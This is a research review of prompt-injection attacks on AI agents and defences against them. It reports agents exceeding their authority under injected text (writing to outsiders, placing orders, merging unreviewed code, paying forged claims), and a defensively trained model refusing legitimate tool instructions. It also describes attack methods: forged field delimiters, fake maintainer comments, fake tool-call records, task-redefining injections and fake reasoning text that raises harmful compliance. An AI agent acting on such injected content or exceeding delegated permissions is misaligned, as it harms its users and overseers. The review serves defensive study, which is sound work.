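| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
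| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents seem to have learned from the history what the user meant by a loose phrase. They did not just become less willing to act, since they still carried out more than nine in ten permitted requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker could shape the early requests so that the agent learns too broad an idea of its role.

Some of the errors are open to dispute. In another conversation, a manager says that the agent can "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks, and the colleague then asks it to mark a task as high priority. In the test, this request counts as outside the agent's authority, but many managers would consider changing the priority an update. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms in real settings. This is a problem for any defence based on judgement, because developers can't measure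 how often an agent judges wrongly until they agree on the right answers.

In a final experiment, a colleague made two requests of the agent in the same email thread. The user had authorised the first, an internal task such as creating a ticket, but not the second, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. Across 100 scenarios, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65%, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. No email contained a false claim. The agents apparently treated permission for one request as permission for both because the requests arrived together.

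When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A clear rule therefore largely succeeded where judgement had failed. Ordinary code could also enforce this rule by comparing each recipient's address with the organisation's domain, so the experiment supports enforcement outside the model at least as much as it supports better judgement.

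### Two situations the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the claim in their paper's title with an argument that doesn't depend on how good a model is. The email about the travel refund could arrive in two situations. In one, the department head has approved the refund, so the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker has written the same email and nobody has approved anything. In this example, everything the agent can see is identical in both situations, including the conversation so far and the results of any checks it has made.

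The agent may decide at random, but it has to use the same probability in both situations because it has the same information. Let p be the probability that it pays. It then makes the wrong choice with probability p when the approval is forged, and with probability 1 − p when the approval is genuine:

P(pays | forged) + P(refuses | genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice on the same information has an error rate of 100% in one situation and zero in the other.

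Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 such emails arrive, 990 genuine and 10 forged. An agent that pays 30% of the time will pay about 3 forged claims and refuse about 693 genuine ones. An agent that pays 90% of the time will pay about 9 forged claims and refuse about 99 genuine ones. The two error rates add up to 100% in each case, but the damage differs. A company might accept 10 forged claims for small refunds to avoid refusing its own staff, but refuse every such claim if the payments were large.

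The proof is sound, but it is narrower than the title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. If the department head records approvals in an expense system that the attacker can't alter, the agent can look up the refund and tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each kind of check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but the proof doesn't establish this.

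The proof is not specific to language models either. A human clerk or a conventional program with the same email and records would face the same trade-off. Pant and colleagues, by contrast, meant their theorem to identify a weakness in how current models are built. The argument about indistinguishable situations also does not favour judgement over separation, since better judgement cannot help an agent whose evidence is the same in both cases, and the agent would need more evidence or permission to ask someone.

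### False facts in place of orders

In the experiments above, the agents recognized the emails as emails but mistakenly accepted their claims. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe "agent data injection" attacks, in which a stranger's text imitates the records that an agent's own tools produce.

An email tool, for example, returns a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The email service fills in the sender, so Choi and colleagues call that field trusted data. Anyone can write anything in the body, so it is untrusted. Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text, with ‖ meaning that one text sits inside the other. The attack succeeds if

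LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T‖D_A, D_U))

The left side is the model's response to the input it received, with the attacker's text in the body of the email. The right side is its response if the same text had been part of the trusted record. When the two are almost the same, the model has treated the attacker's text as facts from the email service. The instructions (I) do not change, and the agent continues with the user's task. Attacks on computer memory that changed a stored user number but not the program's instructions worked in a similar way.

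The attacker does this by imitating the punctuation that separates one field or record from the next. Unlike SQL injection, the attack doesn't need the exact character that a parser would recognise. In tests on GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 41.8% of cases with escaped quotation marks, which a parser would treat as ordinary text, and in 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. The tool and the model therefore parse the same text differently, a kind of disagreement between parsers that LangSec researchers warn about.

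Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- On a shopping page, a product review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but gave it the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. Agents that the user had asked to summarise the reviews clicked it and placed an order. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
- On GitHub, a stranger's comment imitated a second comment from a project's maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ran the command it recommended after the user had asked them to apply the maintainer's fix.
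- A proposed change to a project's code came with a description that imitated the record of a tool call fetching the new code, with a harmless change as its result. The same three programming agents reviewed the harmless version and merged the real one without having looked at it.

Choi and colleagues also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 short tasks, such as naming the author of a comment. The attacks made the models return the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured records, and in 33.3% to 100% when it described a web page.

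A test of complete agents compared 108 new attacks using false data, added to AgentDojo, with 935 of the benchmark's existing injected orders. An agent using GPT-5.2 without extra defences did what the attacker wanted in 0.2% of the attacks with injected orders and 49.1% of those with false data. The injected orders were standard ones that nobody had adapted to this model, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 0.2% of the time. The gap is still large enough to show that resistance to injected orders doesn't carry over to false data.

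| Defence | Successful attacks with false data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags help because an attacker who can't guess the tag can't imitate a genuine field. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the shopping attack because it gives page elements unpredictable identifiers. The attacks that still succeeded mostly added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history the agent had to add up. Removing all suspicious punctuation was less practical because it also damaged links and file paths the agent needed to read.

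Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the three large companies had confirmed the attack was valid but had not told his team of any released or planned fix. The site found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research. In a short post on *Agent Data Injection*, Choi adds that the shopping attack on Claude's browser agent still works with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

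These results support Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's claim that separating instructions from data is not enough, but they give less support to replacing it with judgement of context. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need finer separation, between trusted and untrusted data, and the only defence that stopped every attack worked by tracking where each value came from. The agent using that defence also completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent, which is the sort of loss that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to.

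One defence in the comparison, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall software, relied directly on judgement, using a second model to decide whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks that used false data and referred the other 14 to a human, only one of them for the right reason. The actions appeared to fit the request because the second model was reading the same false record as the agent.

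### Checking claims and asking the user

Verifying who wrote each message would prevent many of the attacks in both papers. A search of Michelle's sent mail could expose the forged message. GitHub records the true author of each comment, so ordinary code could pass only the maintainer's comments to the model. The stranger's text would then be excluded, however well it imitated a second comment. In these cases a reliable record already contains the necessary fact, and the developer must make the agent use it.

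Knowing who sent a request doesn't show that the sender is allowed to have what they ask for. The request for the expense approval, for example, really did come from Olivia. The agent could ask the user in such cases, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that this can resolve the ambiguity. Their impossibility argument therefore matters most for agents that have to act without asking the user.

Asking the user helps only if the question contains the facts the user needs. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation in the shopping attack, but its message mentioned only a click on the page and didn't name the button. In the GitHub attack, Claude Code's message described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, because the agent had already misread the comment. A user who relied on these messages had little chance of noticing anything wrong. The software could instead build the message from its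 own records, rather than the model's account, and show the real label of the button or the real author of the comment.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a similar combination. They would train models on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated, and have a separate layer of the system check claims against reliable records. Some claims, such as the story about the client who has been waiting since Monday, would have no record to check against. For those, the agent would have to ask the user or rely on its own judgement, and GPT-5.2's reply to the email about the busy user shows that an attacker can sometimes persuade a model not to ask.

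## Whether a model can be trained or built to keep data and instructions apart

Even critics of separation accept it for simple jobs, such as summarising a web page whose text should never be treated as instructions. Whether a language model can keep data and instructions apart even for these jobs is partly an empirical question, and for some years researchers had no agreed way to measure it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition and a test in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*

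### A score for separation

Their definition treats a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Each test has a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short request unrelated to the task. In one test, the task is to identify the sentiment of a text, the data is a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The tester runs the model once with the probe in the data and once with it in the instructions. The separation score is the average difference between the outputs:

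sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

E is the average over all tests, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. A model that joins its two inputs processes the same text either way, so it scores zero.

The formula gives a higher score for any difference between the outputs, including irrelevant ones. If a model always answered the question about crows, but apologised first whenever the question appeared in the data, its outputs would differ a lot even though it had obeyed the probe both times. Nobody can compute the formula exactly either, because a model has too many possible outputs.

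The practical version avoids both problems by looking for a "witness", a word that almost certainly appears if the model answers the probe and almost never appears otherwise. For the crows, the witness is "murder". The practical score is

score = (witness appears with the probe in the instructions but not in the data) / (witness appears with the probe in the instructions)

Suppose a model obeys 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is the share of those 80 that it doesn't obey in the data, which is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score is the share of all probes that it obeys in the instructions, which is 80%. Testers need both scores because a model that obeyed only four probes in the instructions, and none of those four in the data, would have a perfect separation score but be almost useless.

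Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests on nine models. None of the models had a separate input for data, so the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They then tried several remedies, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and prompts that told the model which part was data. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Separation: no remedy | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: no remedy | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
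|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | 96.6% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 59.7% | 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved separation, but the models then followed fewer of the instructions they were supposed to follow. A better prompt improved GPT-4 on both measures, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the tests. Even with a separation score of 95.3%, it obeyed roughly 400 instructions planted in the tests that it should have treated as data. The scores for models without fine-tuning or a better prompt are somewhat unfair, because the test put the data in the user's message, which developers train models to obey.

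Larger or newer models in the same family often separated data from instructions less well. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, so they drop the probe. The researchers also expected that scaling models up would not solve the problem without explicit remedies. These models are now old, and the 2026 tests by Panthi and colleagues found much lower failure rates. But Claude Opus 4.8 still needed explicit remedies to avoid failures, so the newer results don't contradict the prediction.

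### Marks in the text

A model that scores well on harmless probes may still treat data as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) lists what a guarantee of separation would require. The label on an input must come from an authenticated channel, not from a guess based on the input's content. The system must be able to check the label before it acts, and an attacker must be unable to change it. Nothing labelled as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands. A parameterised query meets all these conditions, which are also a useful test for methods that label a language model's input.

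The simplest method is to label the data within the text. An application can place markers around a CV, insert an unusual character between its words, or encode the whole document for the model to decode. Researchers call these techniques spotlighting. If the closing marker is ordinary text, a candidate who knows it can include it in the CV and make the text after it appear to be outside the data. A random marker for each request is hard to guess, and a candidate can't escape an encoded block because the application encodes everything they write. But neither technique guarantees that the model will treat the candidate's words differently from the developer's.

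Whether spotlighting helps depends on the model. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark. With Qwen3.8-27B, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks. With Gemma-4-12B, that share rose from 39.5% to 43.9%, and the agent completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 84.5%.

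### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The label here is the role tag, which an attacker can't forge in a well-built application. Kariyappa and Suh put the developer's directions at the top, followed by the user, earlier conversation and tool results. If I(C) is the set of all instructions in a conversation C, the model should follow

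A(C) = I(C) \ { i : some j in I(C) outranks i and conflicts with it }

Ranking instructions by source is a looser goal than separation, because an instruction in an email still counts if no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it. Kariyappa and Suh treat any action beyond what a higher-ranking source authorised as a conflict. An email that demands a payment therefore conflicts with a user's request for a summary, even if the user never mentioned payments. But the model has to work out from ordinary language what the higher-ranking source authorised.

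A model can also recognise the ranking but fail to follow it. In one test, the developer told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, but never did when there were eight. When the researchers asked the same model to look for a conflict in the conversation, or a violation in the answer, it was right almost every time. In another case, a model wrote in its reasoning that its answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code in the answer.

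These results suggest that a reliable label isn't enough. The model could identify which instruction had priority, but no mechanism made its output depend on that priority. Kariyappa and Suh added a second pass in which the model checks for conflicts or reviews its draft. The best version for each model removed 81% to 99% of violations of simple formatting and wording rules. But the same kind of model performs the second pass, so this check offers no guarantee either.

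### What preference pairs teach

For StruQ, introduced in 2024, Sizhe Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow instructions inside a block enclosed by special tokens and ignore instructions anywhere else. Their next method, SecAlign, keeps the special tokens but changes the training. Each training example contains a user's instruction, data with an injected instruction, a preferred answer that carries out the user's instruction, and a rejected answer that follows the injected one.

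SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, a training method that increases the margin between the two answers:

m = log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) )

y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to an answer. Suppose both answers start at 1%. If training raises the preferred answer to 2% and lowers the rejected one to 0.5%, the margin is log 4, or about 1.4. The margin is also log 4 if the preferred answer stays at 1% and the rejected one falls to 0.25%. Training on these pairs teaches the model to favour one answer over the other when an injection is present, but it doesn't directly teach the model how to behave when there is no injection, or which feature of the input made the rejected answer wrong.

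The training works well against attacks that resemble its training examples. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested Llama 3.3 70B with a later version of the method, SecAlign++. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 23.1% to 2.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose from 53.7% to 67.0%. SecAlign++'s developers had also noticed this improvement on ordinary tasks and had not expected it.

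The SecAlign++ model did much worse on some inputs unlike those in training. When school maths questions each followed one worked example, the original model answered 93.7% correctly and the SecAlign++ model 2.0%. The trained model often answered a worked example instead of the actual question. In a longer conversation, it wrote a Pad Thai recipe after a question about Thai food, and when the user then asked why one shouldn't give a mouse a cookie, it went back to the recipe.

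One likely reason is that the correct instruction comes before the injected one in the training examples, so a model can give the right answers by obeying whichever instruction comes first. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained on roles learned this kind of positional shortcut. Shilov and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, accept that more varied training data might prevent these failures. SecAlign++ also made tool calls in about 30% of cases where the user had asked only for an email summary. SecAlign behaved similarly in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired-email tests.

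As with instruction hierarchies, the attacker can't forge the special tokens if the application filters them out. But the label enters the model only at the input, and later layers use it only to the extent they learned to in training.

### Labels inside the model

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers then transform. Special tokens mark the edges of a block but leave the embeddings of the tokens inside it unchanged. Some researchers instead mark every token. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds one learned list of numbers to the embedding of each instruction token and another to that of each data token.

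*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "approve" therefore has one embedding in the recruiter's request and another in the CV. The application selects which tokens to rotate before the model processes them, and no text in the CV can change that selection. Pant and colleagues exempt designs with an unforgeable mark of this kind from their impossibility theorem.

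Zverev and colleagues trained ASIDE on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. Compared with models that had delimiters and the same training, ASIDE raised the separation score on every model, with the smallest gain on Llama 2 7B (12.3 percentage points) and the largest on Mistral 7B (44.1 points). In one set of tests with instructions hidden in text, the average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. In another, which used injections like those in StruQ's tests, it was still 28.1%, down from 45.6%. The models remained about as useful on most measures.

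ASIDE applies the rotation only once, at the input, but the effect persists in later layers. A simple classifier distinguished instructions from data perfectly in the first layer, and in later layers it remained more accurate than with the other designs. With ISE, the classifier also started out perfect, but its accuracy later fell to roughly what it was with an ordinary model. The rotation also affected behaviour, since ASIDE followed nearly twice as many probes when the researchers removed it from the probes' tokens.

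However, later layers don't have to use the label, and ASIDE reduced the confusion between data and instructions without eliminating it. The researchers found a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B that indicated an instruction. This pattern appeared on 39% of the probe's tokens in the ordinary model and on 15% with ASIDE.

ASIDE did not transfer easily to a larger model used as an agent. Shilov and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on ASIDE, tried several ways of adapting it to the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B. With ASIDE, the model mostly lost the ability to make usable tool calls, completing 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks. ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges, so their results on usefulness were a poor guide to how it would work in an agent.

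To keep the label from fading, a designer can supply it again at every layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) do this in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. Their method, AIR, adds a learned list of numbers for each privilege level at each layer, which increases the size of an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.005%. They report that attacks optimised using the model's internal calculations succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier labelling methods, without a significant loss of usefulness. All the attacks tried to make the model print one fixed word, which is much simpler than getting an agent to misuse a tool. AIR ensures that the label is present at each layer, but training can still produce layers that make no use of it.

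### Gates on the model's attention

Shilov and colleagues go further with Heads of Security (HoS), which changes how much the model reads from each source. A model carries out attention in many parallel units called heads. HoS gives each head a separate gate for trusted and untrusted text:

weight on j = gate_j · exp(score_j) / Σ_k gate_k · exp(score_k)

Here score_j is the head's usual score for position j, and the sum covers all positions. If a head gives equal scores to the recruiter's request and the hidden line in a CV, each would normally receive half of the head's attention. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request receives 91% and the hidden line 9%. The application labels text as trusted or untrusted, and the model learns the gate values during training. Some heads sharply reduce their attention to untrusted text, while others maintain or increase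 it so that the model can still read the CV.

This is closer to enforcement than a label that a layer may ignore, because the gate applies whatever the CV contains. But the gate never closes completely. A gate of 0.1 is equivalent to subtracting about 2.3 from the head's score, so an attacker who can raise the score by that much cancels it. HoS also treats the model's own output as trusted. If the model copies the hidden line into its notes, the copy gets a trusted label, whereas FIDES would still label it untrusted.

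On AgentDojo, HoS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. With HoS, the model scored 93.2% on maths questions when given one worked example, close to its original score. Attacks tailored to HoS succeeded less often than those tailored to SecAlign++, though some still worked. The largest drawback appeared on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text sometimes contains instructions that the agent needs to follow. The completion rate there fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. HoS also reduced the share of email injections that GPT-OSS-20B flagged from 11.0% to 3.1%.

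### Typed input and the size of the tests

A stricter architecture would give each input a type, as a programming language does with numbers and text, and prevent anything typed as data from reaching certain operations. The model still has to use the CV, so a designer would have to decide which operations to protect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) still lists typed regions of context and data blocks that cannot execute as research directions.

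*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) enforces its strict rule outside the model. Each input gets a trust level based on the channel it arrived on, regardless of its content. A monitor uses only trusted inputs to determine which operation the model is performing and whether it may take an outside action. The paper includes a proof for this boundary, but only measurements of how well the model judges the content it reads. The proof therefore supports enforcing separation outside a model more than it supports building separation into one.

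Researchers have mostly tested internal labels on small models. Kariyappa and Suh used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the original ASIDE tests went up to 13 billion. The HoS test on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, is much more informative about practical use, but that model is far behind current frontier models. A developer can't add any of these designs to a commercial model through its usual interface, because the designs change calculations that only the provider controls.

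### When a tool's instructions are legitimate

Dhouib and colleagues question whether models should ignore every instruction in a tool's output. In their example, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The website returns an instruction to enter a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password, but a version with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code.

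The defensive training had repeatedly penalised the model for following directions in tool output and given it little incentive to follow useful ones. Dhouib and colleagues treat the trained model's behaviour as a failure, although it kept data and instructions apart. A test of separation would give the original model a lower score for doing what the user wanted.

Their method, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. This copy invents small tasks with working tools, including tasks in which a tool's output contains a necessary instruction, and then solves them. It also writes injections to insert into the tools' outputs. A second copy, the student, trains on the same tasks with and without the injections. At each token, the student has to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave without an injection:

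L = Σ_i KL( q_i ‖ p(· | h′_i) )

Here q_i is the frozen copy's distribution for the next token, p is the student's, and h′_i is the conversation so far, which may contain an injection. KL measures how far the student's distribution is from the frozen copy's and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to continue as though the injection were absent while still responding to the rest of the tool's output.

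The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B. The attack figures are the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal was reached.

| Defence | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
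| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

RAISED avoided most of the loss in task completion that SecAlign++ caused on AgentDyn, where legitimate outside instructions matter most. Part of the improvement came from the training tasks. Dhouib and colleagues first used preference training on a standard collection of tool-use examples, and the agent completed 48.6% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks. With the same training on RAISED's own tasks, it completed 55.6%, and with the new objective in place of preference training, 60.0%. Better examples recovered much of the loss, so a loss as large as SecAlign++'s is not an inevitable result of resisting injections.

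However, RAISED gives up strict separation. During training, the researchers know which sentences are injections because they inserted them. In use, an injected sentence and a legitimate one can arrive from the same tool under the same role tag, and the model has to tell them apart by their content and context. An attacker therefore only needs to write something that resembles a necessary step, without forging a label. The training injections were generated by a model that was not given the user's request, so they may have been easier to recognise than those of an attacker who knew or guessed the task.

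Dhouib and colleagues claim only that RAISED resists fixed attacks. They also tested it against software that learns to improve its injections against a particular model, but in most runs no injection succeeded, so the software had nothing to learn from. They don't count those runs as evidence that RAISED can withstand an attacker who adapts.

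## How trained separation holds up against attackers

Dhouib and colleagues were right to be cautious about RAISED, because a model can resist every attack in a collection and still be easy to attack in other ways. AgentDojo's standard attack, for example, is a single template that the tester fills in with the attacker's goal. A developer who trains a model on similar injections, or adjusts a filter until it catches them, will measure a low attack success rate without learning much about how the system handles other wordings, such as those a job candidate might hide in a CV.

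An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a defence needs to survive such attacks before anyone calls it robust. They point out that research on fooling image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In their view, no experiment can prove that a defence works, so its developers can only try as hard as possible to break it and report that they failed.

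### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which adds a computer-optimised prompt).
- Training: StruQ, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, a Llama 3.3 70B model from the SecAlign family.
- Filtering: the detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
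- Secret checks: Data Sentinel, which tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted text, and MELON, which reruns the agent with a harmless request and looks for tool calls that it makes anyway.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The other ten address prompt injection.

All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing a text, testing it, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. One used the model's internals to calculate which token changes would help. Another trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress, and gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In a search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts while another scored them from 1 to 10. People also wrote attacks by hand in a public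 contest.

Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of test cases. StruQ failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but the attack got past it every time. RPO and Circuit Breakers failed in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively.

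The next table covers defences that a developer can add to an existing model. It shows the share of 80 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker achieved their goal, first with the standard template and then with a search that could make up to 800 attempts per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: template | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
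| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. Tested with the template alone, it appeared to need no defence, but the search attack succeeded in three-quarters of cases. Successful searches were fairly short, with a median of between 13 and 46 attempts for Gemini and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

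PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. MELON depended partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge. When the attacker knew about the second run, the search soon found texts that called for different behaviour in each run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

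Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of the attacks they selected could not work on an agent that commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. The study is therefore evidence against trained models, prompts and filters, but it provides little evidence about enforcement outside the model.

### More than 500 human attackers

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants. They attacked agents in 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, and could watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls before revising their text. Most submissions failed, but participants eventually beat every challenge. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it.

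MELON's result in that challenge can accurately be described as either a 0.4% attack success rate or a complete failure. The low rate measures how often submissions worked, but the owner of a valuable system needs to know whether anyone can get in. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, so the participants' perfect score came from many people trying different ideas.

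The success rates of submissions don't reliably show which defence is better. With PromptGuard added, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model more vulnerable. Participants differed greatly in skill and chose which challenges to enter, so the two groups of submissions aren't comparable.

The contestants and the software both had advantages over a job applicant, who usually sends one CV and never sees how the model responded. But an attacker can often rehearse. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI used against an AI agent from Andon Labs, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then used its attacks on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100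 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Injections that resemble the user's task

The successful attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues often presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, and many didn't tell the model to abandon that task. Prompt sandwiching is weak against this approach, because repeating the user's request only reminds the agent of the goal that the false step supposedly serves. Filtering is also difficult, because a claim that company policy requires an extra step looks like ordinary office correspondence, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine correspondence.

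The attack on Data Sentinel used text that resembled the user's task even more closely. The user had asked the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, but the attacker wanted it to detect spam. The attacker's text kept the form of the user's task but redefined its terms. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. Similarly, a candidate could write a CV that redefines what counts as relevant experience, without demanding approval or mentioning the model's instructions.

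Tests of separation that use unrelated requests, such as the question about crows, don't cover this kind of attack, because a model can learn to ignore requests unrelated to its task and still follow a false description of the task.

### Style and role tags

Nasr and colleagues measured how often defences fail but did not study why. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell propose that models often identify the source of a text by its style, even when a role tag marks a different source.

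They tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Ordinary conversations would be bad training material, because text with a user's tag usually also sounds like a user. The researchers instead took passages from web pages and placed each one under five different tags, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool's output. Since the words were identical, a probe could learn only what the tag changed. For each token t with internal state h_t, it then estimated the probability that the model was representing the token as, for example, its own reasoning:

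CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

In a conversation about gardening, the model's real reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's. The researchers repeated the test on four open models, using text from 200 real conversations. User-style text labelled as a tool's output still registered as 76% to 88% user text, and never as more than 20% tool output.

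One security test used an attack that places text resembling a model's own reasoning in a user's message or a tool's output. On a benchmark of harmful requests, six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of requests, with or without standard jailbreaks. Under the new attack, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the inserted text gave absurd justifications and 63% when it gave plausible ones, so the models apparently weren't evaluating the argument. When another model rewrote the text in plainer language but kept the argument, attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

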